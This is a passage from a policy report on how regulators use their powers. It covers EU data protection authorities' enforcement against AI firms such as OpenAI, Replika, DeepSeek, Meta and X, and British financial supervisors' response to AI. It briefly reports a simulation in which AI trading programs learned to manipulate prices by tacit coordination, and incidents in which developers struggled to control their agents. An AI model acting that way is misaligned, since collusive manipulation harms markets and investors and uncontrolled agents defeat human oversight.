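| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Consistency is 2.0 / 2.4, or 0.83, just above the threshold of 0.8 that Sivan-Sevilla used. Authority C lowers the result most, because it lacks resources but largely follows its strategy. Authority D does not lower it, because it fails to follow its strategy for some other reason, and a lack of resources could still be enough to cause failure elsewhere. A second measure, coverage, is the share of the outcome that the condition accounts for. It is the same 2.0 divided by the total of the y scores, or 0.77.

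Sivan-Sevilla tested four conditions. Two were the number of technical specialists and whether the authority said it had enough resources. The third was press attention, measured by how many articles in major national news sources mentioned data protection each year. The last was whether the authority's budget depended on the fines it collected. These combinations passed his thresholds:

| Outcome | Conditions | Authorities | Consistency |
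|---|---|---|---|
| Wide monitoring | Many technical staff, enough resources, budget not tied to fines | France, Poland, United Kingdom | 0.902 |
| Wide monitoring | Few technical staff, too few resources | Belgium, Czech Republic, Netherlands, Romania, Slovakia | 0.901 |
| Actions unlike strategy | Few technical staff, too few resources, budget not tied to fines | Belgium, Czech Republic, Netherlands, Romania | 1.000 |
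| Actions unlike strategy | More technical staff, too few resources, little press attention, budget tied to fines | Bulgaria | 0.925 |

Both well-resourced and poorly resourced authorities chose wide monitoring, so resources do not explain that choice for the whole group. But the poorly resourced ones often failed to carry it out. Sivan-Sevilla concludes that they lacked the money and expertise to act on their strategies, and this is convincing in the Dutch and Romanian cases.

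The Czech case fits that explanation badly. The Czech authority investigated few complaints but fined far more often than its lenient strategy would suggest. The study counts any large gap between strategy and action, in either direction, so it groups the Czech authority with those that did less than they intended. In the draft's text, Sivan-Sevilla also lists Slovakia among the authorities that could not act, but his results exclude it because of its record of investigations and fines. Estonia is a different kind of exception because it said it had enough resources, yet it investigated and fined much less than its strategy implied.

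Press attention did not go with stricter enforcement. None of the four conditions explained how coercive an authority's strategy was.

### Budgets that depend on fines

Sivan-Sevilla calls Bulgaria's record puzzling because the authority reported a mild strategy but then investigated and fined at very high rates. He suspects that its budget gave it a reason to fine. The three authorities in his sample whose budgets were tied to fines, those of Bulgaria, Slovakia and Hamburg, were also the only three with high rates of both investigation and fining.

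Later figures from noyb are consistent with this. It calculated the share of cases before each national authority that ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023. The average was 1.3%. Slovakia had the highest rate, at 6.8%, followed by Bulgaria at 4.2%. Three authorities are far too few to prove that the budget rule caused this, and they may differ from the others in other ways. Still, this is the clearest link between a feature of these authorities and their actions, and that feature is a financial incentive set by national rules.

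Frequent fines do not necessarily change much, either. Slovakia's 542 fines in 2025 averaged under €900, which a large company would hardly notice.

### Strategy as a substitute for culture

The survey covered what an authority does, but not what its staff believe their job to be. An authority could be reluctant to fine without a warning because its staff share a belief that they should educate companies, but it could equally be because of national law or fear of losing in court. The answers were also self-reported, so an authority concerned for its reputation had a reason to describe itself as strict.

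If strategy is a fair substitute for culture, the study counts against the predictive version of the claim, because the authorities' stated strictness was almost unrelated to their investigations or fines. But the study was not a proper test of that version, because most of the enforcement figures predated the survey and so could not have been forecast from its answers.

Culture could play a larger role in how authorities choose their strategies. In the study, money, expertise, press attention and budget rules did not explain the use of coercion at all, and five poorly resourced authorities still set out to monitor widely. Sivan-Sevilla attributes their choice to factors he did not measure, which could include culture.

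One question comes close to measuring a shared assumption about the job. The GDPR requires every authority to handle complaints, yet only six of the 18 said they had to deal with each one. In later interviews by FRA, most officials said the GDPR required them to respond to every complaint. The two questions were not identical, and national procedures may account for some of the difference. But whether staff see complaints as a duty or as a source of leads affects how they spend their time, and researchers could ask them about it directly.

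### Too little money or too little will

FRA carried out 70 interviews between June 2022 and June 2023, covering the authorities of all 27 member states. At most authorities, its researchers spoke separately to the head, an official responsible for international cooperation, and one who handled complaints or investigations. A large majority said that inadequate staff and money were a major obstacle to doing everything the GDPR requires.

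The authorities spent much of their time on complaints, including minor and repetitive ones. Some officials said this left their authority unable to open investigations on its own initiative. This limits an authority's ability to detect breaches more than its ability to act on them, because an authority that works only from complaints usually learns about a breach after someone else has noticed it.

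Authorities also had trouble recruiting, because they compete with private companies for lawyers and IT specialists who understand data protection. In some countries they must hire through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists who then need training. FRA recommended better pay to reduce turnover.

Officials reported political pressure less often than in FRA's earlier research. A few worried about ministries that both approve the authority's budget and run large databases of personal data. A shortage of money can also weaken actual independence without direct interference, because an authority that cannot afford its own investigations cannot easily check on the government.

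Officials have an obvious interest in saying that they need more money. noyb rejects that excuse, pointing out that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% in four years without a significant increase in fines. It blames a lack of political will to confront technology companies. noyb is not neutral, since it campaigns for tougher enforcement and brings cases against those companies, but the Dutch figures are a fair challenge to the view that money alone would solve the problem.

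The number of fines is, however, a crude measure of an authority's will to enforce the law. An authority can also change a company's behaviour with an order or a ban, and many complaints are too trivial to deserve a fine. France's authority issued fines in only 0.1% of cases by noyb's count, one of the lowest rates in Europe, but its fines are among the largest. The newest figures, for 2025, also show that how willing an authority looks to enforce the law depends heavily on the measure used.

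| Authority | Number of fines | Total | Average fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 542 | €0.5 million | €900 |
| Germany (all authorities) | 499 | €48.1 million | €96,000 |
| Spain | 324 | €45.2 million | €140,000 |
| Italy | 190 | €15.0 million | €79,000 |
| France | 84 | €486.9 million | €5.8 million |
| Ireland | 4 | €530.8 million | €132.7 million |
| Netherlands | 4 | €1.2 million | €301,000 |
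| Sweden | 3 | €0.02 million | €8,000 |

Ireland and France together account for 88% of the €1.16 billion total. Almost all of Ireland's share is a single €530 million fine on TikTok for transferring users' data to China. The law firm Skadden (2026) sorts regulators by the number and size of their fines in recent years, and places Ireland and the Netherlands among those that fine rarely but heavily.

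If such habits last for years, they could reflect either culture or which companies a country hosts. Some habits do not last. Sweden's authority imposed €12.3 million in fines in 2019 and 2020, when it reported one of the most coercive strategies in Sivan-Sevilla's survey, but only €23,350 in 2025. One year's total can fall by chance, though, because it depends so much on whether there is a single large case.

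The authorities' workload is still growing. They received an average of 443 reports of data breaches a day in the year to late January 2026, 22% more than the year before, according to DLA Piper. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that organisations report only breaches likely to put people at high risk. This change in the law would free some staff for investigations, regardless of the authorities' culture.

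The Board has also tried to make up for missing expertise by hiring outside specialists to produce tools and training for the authorities. In October 2025 it ran a course on auditing AI for 50 participants from 24 countries. This helps small authorities that cannot recruit their own specialists, but they still need staff who stay long enough to use the training. The Board's secretariat is small too, with 47 staff and a budget of €8.8 million in 2025. Its head, Isabelle Vereecken, says staffing no longer matches its needs, although it secured an increase for 2026.

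### Leaders who changed an authority's style

An authority can also change its approach when a new leader arrives. Righettini (2011), in *Institutionalization, Leadership and Policy Style*, compared how the French and Italian authorities' regulatory work developed under the 1995 directive that preceded the GDPR. She concluded that leaders played a crucial role in changing each authority's style, even though the two countries have different legal traditions.

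This gives some support to the idea that people inside an authority shape how it uses its powers. But a leader's priorities become part of the authority's culture only if staff share them and keep to them after the leader has gone. The French authority also gained a new president in 2004, the same year a new law allowed it to fine companies, so the change of leadership alone cannot explain stricter enforcement afterwards.

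## The Italian and Irish data protection authorities on AI products

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, has been Europe's most aggressive against AI companies. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is responsible for more of the large ones but usually negotiates with them. The GDPR gives both authorities the same powers, but they have mostly dealt with different kinds of company. The Garante issued its boldest orders against companies with no base in the EU, which any national authority may act against, while the DPC is the lead authority for companies based in Dublin. Their different approaches therefore may not simply reflect how each agency sees its role, the Garante as a public enforcer and the DPC as a negotiating supervisor.

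### Italy's orders against ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The Garante opened a case on its own initiative after reading about the bug in the press, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, it temporarily banned OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, from using the data of people in Italy. Apart from the leak, the Garante doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training its models on personal data, and objected that the company told people too little and did not check users' ages.

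OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy. On 11 April the Garante agreed to lift the ban if the company made certain changes. Within weeks OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training, and introduced an age check. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) argues that OpenAI made these changes because a regulator forced it to, and the timing supports this.

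The Garante then moved more slowly. It opened formal proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November, 19 months after the ban. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug, and on 15 February 2024 the DPC recognised it as the company's European establishment.

In March 2026 a judge at the Tribunale di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the fine because the Garante had lost its authority over the case. The judge examined only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, so she did not decide whether the company had broken the law.

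The Garante had tried to avoid this problem by dividing the case, sending Ireland the breaches it thought were continuing and keeping those it thought had ended before February 2024. The judge rejected the distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board under which a case passes to the new lead authority if a company sets up its first European base before another authority has made a final decision. The opinion deals "mainly" with continuing breaches, but the judge took "mainly" to leave room for finished ones. She added that if jurisdiction depended on the type of breach, a court would have to examine the merits before it knew who could decide them. She also noted that other authorities had sent their ChatGPT files to Ireland.

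Christakis and Monga (2026), in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find this unpersuasive. They doubt that the DPC can punish conduct from before OpenAI had any Irish establishment, and if the DPC can't, nobody can. For example, OpenAI's deadline for reporting the leak passed before its Irish subsidiary existed. PPC Land (2026) reported in June that the Garante could still appeal to Italy's Court of Cassation.

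By the judge's reasoning, though, this objection would not have applied to a final decision made before 15 February 2024. The Garante issued its emergency ban quickly but was too slow to complete the case that was meant to follow. It had ten and a half months after the ban to reach a decision, and opened formal proceedings only 20 days before that period ended.

The case of Replika, a chatbot that plays a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner, followed a similar pattern. The Garante blocked the app, run by the American company Luka, in February 2023 after press reports and its own tests suggested that it put children at risk. Luka claimed to exclude minors but had no age check at the time, according to the authority's press release, *AI* (2025). The Garante fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. Luka had introduced an age check by then, but technical tests showed that it was still deficient.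 The Garante ordered the company to comply and opened a new inquiry into how it had trained the underlying model. Luka appealed.

The Garante acted fastest against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. On 28 January 2025 it asked the companies behind it what personal data they collected. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered a block. The order largely kept DeepSeek out of the Italian market rather than changing how the chatbot handled data.

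### Ireland's dealings with Meta, X and Google

In June 2024, after intensive talks with the DPC, Meta agreed to pause its plan to train its AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram across the EU. About a week earlier, noyb had filed complaints in eleven countries, and these may also have contributed to Meta's decision.

Meta's pause lasted almost a year. During it, the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, which became the first Europe-wide framework on the subject. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it gave people clearer notices and better ways to object, removed some identifying details from the data, and filtered what its models produced. The DPC acted before the training began, whereas the Garante banned ChatGPT four months after its public release.

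X had already used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a chatbot made by its sister company xAI, when the DPC asked the Irish High Court in August 2024 for an urgent order to make it stop. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI product before, according to Cross-Border Data Forum. X agreed to stop permanently, and the case ended in September without a ruling on whether the training had been legal. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question in April 2025. It opened another in February 2026, after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children.

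The DPC first dealt with Google informally. In 2023 Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard because the DPC wanted more information about privacy, and released it a month later with extra safeguards. In September 2024 the DPC opened an inquiry into whether Google should have assessed the risks to people's rights before using Europeans' data to train PaLM 2, a model Bard had used.

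| Case | First intervention | What the company changed | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (Italy) | Ban, ten days after the bug | Privacy notice, opt-out, age check | Court annulled the fine in March 2026 |
| Replika (Italy) | Block, February 2023 | Age check, still deficient in 2025 | Appeal pending in May 2025 |
| DeepSeek (Italy) | Block, two days after a request for information | Nothing on record | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
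| Meta's models (Ireland) | Talks, before training began | Notices, objections, de-identification, filters | Training resumed in May 2025 |
| Grok's training (Ireland) | High Court application, August 2024 | Stopped using the disputed posts | Inquiry opened in April 2025 |
| Grok's images (Ireland) | Inquiry, February 2026 | Nothing agreed with the DPC on record | Inquiry opened in February 2026 |
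| PaLM 2 (Ireland) | Inquiry, September 2024 | Nothing on record | Inquiry opened in September 2024 |

In March 2026 Cross-Border Data Forum counted the ChatGPT fine as Europe's only final decision on the launch of generative AI. That count omits the Replika fine, but it means the DPC had not yet fined anyone over a launch. The DPC's inquiries can be very slow. According to PPC Land, the EU's General Court held in January 2025 that the DPC had to investigate a complaint about Meta's use of sensitive data that had been made in May 2018, on the GDPR's first day.

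### Enforcer, negotiator or lead authority

The rule about lead authorities explains much of the contrast. OpenAI, Luka and DeepSeek had no lead authority when the Garante moved against them, so it could act alone. It has less freedom when a company has its European headquarters in Dublin. After the scandal over Grok's images, the Garante issued a general warning to people who used such tools and worked with the DPC, which was responsible for X.

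The DPC's duties also give it reasons to negotiate. Other authorities' objections have forced it to raise fines on Meta's companies. It reduced the risk of losing another such dispute by getting the Board's opinion on AI training first. It also has to deal with the same companies for years, like a bank supervisor, whereas the Garante had no continuing relationship with Luka or DeepSeek to protect.

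Yet the law cannot explain why only Italy banned ChatGPT. In March 2023 OpenAI had no lead authority, so about thirty national authorities, including the DPC, had the same power to act. France, Spain, Poland and several German states opened investigations, but none stopped the service. Helen Dixon, then head of the DPC, said in April that regulators should learn more about the technology before rushing into bans that would not stand up.

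That is fairly good evidence that the two authorities saw their job differently, because Dixon described her approach publicly before anyone knew how the Italian case would end. It does not show that their staff agreed. The Garante's board has only four members, who could have chosen a ban regardless of the authority's culture.

Many large companies are based in Ireland, which could make the DPC cautious by overloading it and by giving the country an economic interest in their success. Either kind of caution would explain the DPC's slow inquiries better than its court action against X, which has its European headquarters in Dublin.

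The two authorities' technical staffing is harder to assess because Sivan-Sevilla's survey includes neither of them. The Garante ran its own tests of Replika and the DPC obtained technical safeguards from Meta, so neither obviously lacked the expertise for these cases.

### Disputes over who runs the authorities

In November 2025, *Report*, an investigative programme on the public broadcaster RAI, accused the Garante's board of irregular spending and biased decisions. The Garante and RAI were already in conflict because the Garante had recently fined RAI €150,000 for broadcasting private audio recordings. A Rome court later annulled the fine.

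The board disputed some of the claims, including that all four members had entered the authority's offices on 1 November with outsiders who stayed all night. Garante Privacy (2025) replied that only one member, Guido Scorza, had entered, alone and for a few minutes. Gabrielle Ryan of the website AcademicJobs reports that a staff assembly called on the board to resign. If so, the board's decisions may not reflect the staff's culture.

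On 15 January 2026, LaPresse (2026) reported that prosecutors had issued a search warrant against the Garante's president, Pasquale Stanzione, and its other three board members for alleged corruption and embezzlement. Il Sole 24 Ore reported that prosecutors suspect the board treated companies leniently because of personal relationships, and are examining a €44 million fine for Meta and a fine for ITA Airways. According to Verfassungsblog's *Independence as Immunity* (2026), the Garante greatly reduced the Meta fine, which then lapsed because of alleged procedural delays.

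The members have not accepted these allegations. Scorza denied responsibility but resigned, saying that the Garante needed credibility. Stanzione stayed in office and, according to L'Unione Sarda, said only that he was calm. Ottopagine reported that in June the Court of Auditors, which checks public spending, was also looking into the board's expenses. In July Stanzione asked Parliament to fill Scorza's seat, which had been empty for almost six months.

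In the Verfassungsblog article, Pietro Paolo Gilardino argues that the GDPR protects authorities from outside pressure but leaves nobody to check their integrity. He proposes a European ombudsman who would investigate the authorities' finances and ethics without interfering in their privacy decisions. This would change the law and institutional design, although he also calls for a culture of integrity.

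If prosecutors are right about the Meta fine, self-interest explains the leniency better than a shared view of the job. Otherwise, the Garante may simply have missed a deadline, which would be consistent with its slow pursuit of OpenAI. Either way, a general culture of strict enforcement does not explain the record well, because the four people who approved the Replika fine also handled the Meta case. The authority as a whole kept working during the dispute. In 2025 it issued 506 corrective or punitive measures and collected €37.7 million in fines, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor.

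The Irish dispute is about an appointment, and nobody has alleged a crime. In September 2025 Niamh Sweeney became the DPC's third commissioner. She had worked for Meta for almost eight years and had led Facebook Ireland's public policy team. noyb called her "a US big tech lobbyist policing US big tech", as quoted by PPC Land. The government replied that it had chosen her through an open competition run by the state's recruitment service.

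Sweeney's appointment cannot explain how the DPC handled Meta's training plans, since Meta had resumed training four months before she took office. Her experience could also help the DPC understand the companies it oversees. But her appointment risks the DPC's reputation for fairness, because critics already regard it as lenient. noyb also complains that Ireland has collected only 0.6% of its fines on large companies. This is weak evidence about the DPC's willingness to enforce the law, because billions of euros in fines are still under appeal.

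### Whether the fast decisions were right

No court has confirmed or rejected the Garante's findings about ChatGPT. The Rome judge annulled the fine on jurisdiction alone, and a task force of European authorities published only preliminary views in 2024. The best outside support comes from Canada, where regulators applying a different law reached a similar conclusion about ChatGPT. They found in May 2026 that OpenAI had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, according to PPC Land.

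Findings by other regulators also support the DeepSeek order. In 2025 South Korea's regulator concluded that the service had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and Berlin's data protection authority judged its transfers to China unlawful. Christakis and Monga report that about a dozen European authorities were investigating it in mid-2026. They point out that, on the Rome judge's reasoning, DeepSeek could end all these cases by setting up a European base before any authority reaches a final decision.

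The one court that examined Meta's revised plan early on supported the DPC's slower approach. In May 2025 an appeal court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop the training, finding after a preliminary review that Meta could rely on its legitimate interests instead of users' consent. But Meta had begun training on British users' posts months earlier, under nearly the same law. If that was legal too, the Irish pause delayed a lawful product, though it gave Europeans better safeguards.

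The Garante's speed therefore did not lead to obviously wrong findings. It brought quick changes to ChatGPT, but those came from the threat of losing a market and would have happened without the later fine. The DPC's negotiations also brought changes and produced no decision that a court could annul, but they gave companies no ruling on what the law requires, which a formal decision might have settled.

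### The authorities' role under the AI Act

The EU AI Act is largely a product safety law. Companies must assess, document and monitor high-risk AI systems, and national market surveillance authorities must check that they do. For systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control, justice and elections, governments must assign these checks to a data protection authority or to a body with comparable independence. Authorities that protect fundamental rights can also demand documents that companies keep under the Act. The European AI Office oversees general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

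In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board urged governments to give its members a wider role, arguing that these authorities are independent and already know how AI affects people's rights. The Garante had asked to be Italy's AI authority, but a law of September 2025 gave the main jobs to the national cybersecurity agency and the agency for digital government. Neither is as independent of ministers as the Garante. Ireland divided the work among about fifteen bodies, including the DPC.

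Critics of a larger role for these authorities argue that they are used to judging what has already happened to personal data, whereas the AI Act also requires technical checks on risks that may have nothing to do with privacy. They also complain that companies cannot plan when one country bans a product and others only investigate it. The Garante's reliance on the press would be a particular handicap for overseeing systems used by the police, since outsiders rarely see those systems fail. The DPC's habit of settling problems before launch suits product safety better, provided it can get information from organisations that do not want to give it.

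The argument for these authorities is strongest where the state uses AI, because both have challenged their own governments. In 2021 the Garante refused to approve the Italian Interior Ministry's live facial recognition system. In 2025 the DPC fined Ireland's Department of Social Protection €550,000 over the facial scans the department collected for a public services card.

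## British financial regulators and AI in banking and markets

British financial supervisors have long experience and direct access to the firms they oversee, so they rarely depend on newspapers to learn of problems, unlike the Garante, which opened its ChatGPT case after press reports of a bug. They have noticed most of the obvious risks from AI early but have been slower to make firms address them. In January 2026, a committee of MPs accused them of waiting to see what would happen.

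### The rules that already apply

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Bank of England, the central bank, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. The FCA and the PRA can fine firms, restrict their business and bar people from senior jobs.

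Neither the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) nor the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has written a separate rulebook for AI. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to seek good outcomes for ordinary customers, whatever technology the firms use, and another set of rules makes named executives answerable for their part of the business. In 2023 the PRA issued principles for managing the risks of the models banks rely on. The principles apply to any kind of model, but the PRA deliberately included points relevant to AI.

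Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, defended this approach in a letter to the MPs, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She argued that AI is changing quickly, so regulation should be flexible and focus on outcomes. In 2022 the Bank and the FCA asked whether their rules needed to change, and many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely. She added that the industry had welcomed the PRA's approach.

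Firms said that the rules did not stop them from using AI, but this is weak evidence that the rules prevent AI from doing harm. The rules do seem to have some effect. RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026) reports that, at meetings with the Bank in late 2025, firms described cautious risk departments and traditional methods of checking models that slowed their AI projects. The summary also recommends minimum standards for outside suppliers of AI, even though the discussion was about removing obstacles.

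### What the regulators found

The Bank of England and the FCA survey firms about AI every two years. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded in 2026 and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. The regulators warn against comparing the years too closely because the respondents and the questions changed.

| Finding | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
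| Firms using AI | 58% | 75% | 86% |
| Share of AI systems from outside suppliers | – | 33% | 39% |
| Share of the most important AI systems from outside suppliers | – | 35% | 53% |
| Three largest providers' share of cloud services | – | 73% | 79% (includes computing power) |

The technology also changed between the last two surveys. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, made up 17% of AI uses in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Two years later, generative AI made up 56% of the systems firms reported. The categories are not identical, but the difference in definition can't easily explain such a large increase.

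Dependence on a few suppliers is the best-documented risk. If one cloud company fails or sends out a faulty update, many banks could lose the same service at once. A bank that buys a model may also know little about how it works. In 2024, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, according to Financial Institutions News. In 2026, only 24% claimed a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

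Of the firms that completed the 2026 questionnaire, 94% had a firm-wide AI policy or set of principles, but only about half reported monitoring their systems continuously or reviewing them periodically.

The regulators worry mostly about what AI trading could do in the future. If many funds use similar models that react to the same news, they may all sell together, which pushes the price down and prompts more selling. 凤凰网 also describes a simulation by Wharton business school researchers in which trading programs learned to manipulate prices without communicating, by responding to one another's trades. Breeden says the Bank is working with foreign authorities on its own simulations to learn when AI traders would behave alike and how to prevent it.

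Few firms have given AI that much freedom yet. In the 2026 survey, 80% of firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed AI agents, systems that can carry out a series of steps towards a goal, but only 2%, or about two firms, had given them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, make payments or approve customer outcomes within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater all leave trading decisions to people.

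Cyberattack looks more urgent. Some 57% of firms rated the current risk of criminals exploiting AI-related threats on a large scale as high or severe, and 80% expected it to be within one to three years. In July 2026 the Bank named AI as a growing source of risk to the financial system (The News International, *Bank of England warns AI poses growing threat to financial stability*, 2026). By November the FPC thought that better AI agents and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were making cyber and operational risks a "more prominent threat" (Bank of England, *Financial Stability Report*, 2026). The report also cited recent incidents in which developers had trouble controlling their agents.

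The FPC had identified all of these areas by April 2025. In October 2025 it also began to warn that AI companies' share prices could fall sharply, at a time when the industry was borrowing more to build data centres. The regulators detected the risk from autonomous trading before it had caused a crisis.

A survey mostly collects what firms already know and are willing to tell their regulator. A bank that has not noticed that its credit model is unreliable cannot report the problem, so examiners have to test individual systems to find such faults.

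### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, opened its *AI in financial services* inquiry in February 2025. It wrote to AI companies that September, according to the inquiry's parliamentary record (2025), and reported on 20 January 2026. The MPs concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and urged them to abandon their "wait and see" approach (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026).

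The MPs made three main recommendations. The Bank and the FCA should run stress tests designed around AI. The FCA should explain by the end of 2026 how consumer protection rules apply to AI and how well senior managers must understand the systems they oversee. The Treasury should bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight by the same date. It already had the power to do this, and the MPs could not see why it had been so slow to use it.

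The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA rejected the "wait and see" label. According to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026), their common position is that existing rules already cover AI and that they will intervene in proportion to the risk. The Treasury added that it did not want adoption at any cost.

Breeden gave the most detailed reply. She listed the 2022 discussion paper, the 2023 principles, the surveys, meetings with firms, a consortium of experts from the public and private sectors, and work with the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had also written two scenarios of AI-assisted cyberattacks for firms to rehearse.

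This was a lot of work, but most of it was studying AI or advising firms about it. Her letter mentions no case in which the Bank made a firm change or withdraw an AI system, though there may have been some, given how confidential supervision is. Still, she mainly answered the charge that the regulators were idle, while the MPs' complaint was that they had not acted on what they knew.

### What has happened since

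| The MPs' recommendation | Response by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stress tests designed around AI | The Bank promised scenario analysis, AI scenarios in cyber tests and simulations of trading |
| FCA guidance on consumer protection and senior managers | The FCA published examples of good and poor practice |
| Oversight of major AI and cloud providers | The Treasury designated nine suppliers, including four cloud companies |

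The Bank agreed that stress tests were useful, but it did not promise a separate one for AI. Its economists are examining different ways AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and markets, and the results will inform its broader stress tests. This work helps the Bank prepare, but a dedicated test would go further if it required each bank to estimate its own losses from, say, the failure of a model that several lenders use to approve loans.

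In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (FCA, 2026), a collection of examples from its supervision, its contact with firms and its programmes for trying out AI products. The examples can show a firm what the regulator likes, but they are less useful to a manager who wants to know the legal minimum.

Oversight of suppliers has changed the most. Parliament created the power to oversee them in 2023 and the detailed rules took effect in January 2025, but the rules apply only to suppliers that the Treasury designates as "critical third parties". The first four, designated in July 2026, were Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

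These companies must now manage the risks to their critical services and keep regulators informed during major incidents. The regulators oversee only the resilience of those services, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). They can examine whether a cloud service will keep running, but the regime does not task them with judging whether a model that runs on it gives sound answers. The Treasury has not designated OpenAI or Anthropic, although the MPs had asked for AI providers to be designated as well as cloud providers. Breeden says an AI supplier could qualify if its failure threatened financial stability.

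The FCA's thinking on AI has also changed. In January 2026 it began a review of AI in consumer finance, which *AI in financial services* (Mitton and Smith, 2026) calls the Mills Review. Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive behind it, reported in July. He described an "arms race" and wanted regulators to have more power over AI, according to an AI-generated summary on the Chinese financial site 金融界, *英央行发布半年度评估！AI暗藏金融稳定多重风险，FCA称监管陷军备竞赛* (2026). He also urged the FCA to examine whether its rules cover people using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to manage their money. PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026) likewise presents the FCA as seeking tougher rules. Only three months earlier, Parliament had published the FCA's assurance that existing frameworks applied.

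Mills also thought that regulators would have to use AI themselves to keep up. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found the industry ahead of its regulators worldwide. The Bank already uses AI for forecasting and office work, and the PRA is exploring language models that could help supervisors extract data from documents.

### Caution, judgement or instruction

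The evidence is mixed on whether the lack of AI rules comes from a culture of caution, in which officials treat new rules as a last resort. Such a culture would show most clearly where the regulators could act without ministers. The Bank chose scenario analysis when it could have announced an AI stress test, and the FCA chose examples over new requirements, which both suggest caution. But the regulators also wrote a complete set of rules for critical suppliers within about a year and a half of getting the power, and Mills asked for further powers. Officials who disliked new rules on principle would probably have done neither.

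The regulators say they considered the question and decided that existing rules were enough for now. In April 2026 the FPC judged that firms were not yet using advanced AI in ways that endangered the financial system, though it warned that the risk could grow rapidly. The survey that autumn supported this view of trading, since hardly any firms had autonomous agents. The survey was less reassuring about suppliers, because firms already depended on outsiders for more than half of their most important AI systems. If low adoption is the reason for holding back, the regulators' position should change as adoption grows. Breeden said the PRA intended to build on its model principles in 2026, which would be one sign of such a change.

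There is also direct evidence of political pressure. On 28 January 2026, eight days after the MPs demanded tougher oversight, ministers asked the regulators to publish a plan for enabling safe innovation with AI. They also asked for annual reports on how supervision supported innovation and growth, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* describes finance as one of the industries best placed to gain from AI immediately. Since 2023, the FCA and the PRA have also had a secondary legal duty to support growth and international competitiveness.

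The Bank and the FCA were already discussing how existing rules applied to AI in 2022, before the growth duty and well before the January request. This suggests that the policy began as the regulators' deliberate judgement rather than as a response to political instruction. Political pressure may explain why the policy lasted, since a regulator that must report every year on how it helps innovation has a reason to avoid rules that firms would call a burden. Shared caution among staff may have contributed at both stages, but the evidence consists of letters and published policies, from which it is hard to tell what individual supervisors believe.

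The delay over cloud companies is easier to explain. By November 2024 the regulators had published both their survey figures on concentration and the rules for overseeing critical suppliers. But however assertive they were, they could not apply those rules to Amazon or Microsoft until the Treasury designated the companies in July 2026. The Treasury usually acts on the regulators' recommendations, so the regulators may have been responsible for part of the delay.

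## The UK AI Security Institute

British financial regulators have strong legal powers but have been slow to use them on AI. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests the most advanced AI models, has no legal powers over developers. It has plenty of money, skilled technical staff, and a culture closer to a research laboratory's than a ministry's. If culture matters more than powers, the institute should be able to find risks and get companies to fix them without legal powers.

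### From a taskforce to a security institute

In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that the pace of AI development surprised even them. His government set up a taskforce to study the most advanced models, chaired by the technology investor Ian Hogarth. That November, at an international summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. Leading companies have voluntarily let the institute test models before release.

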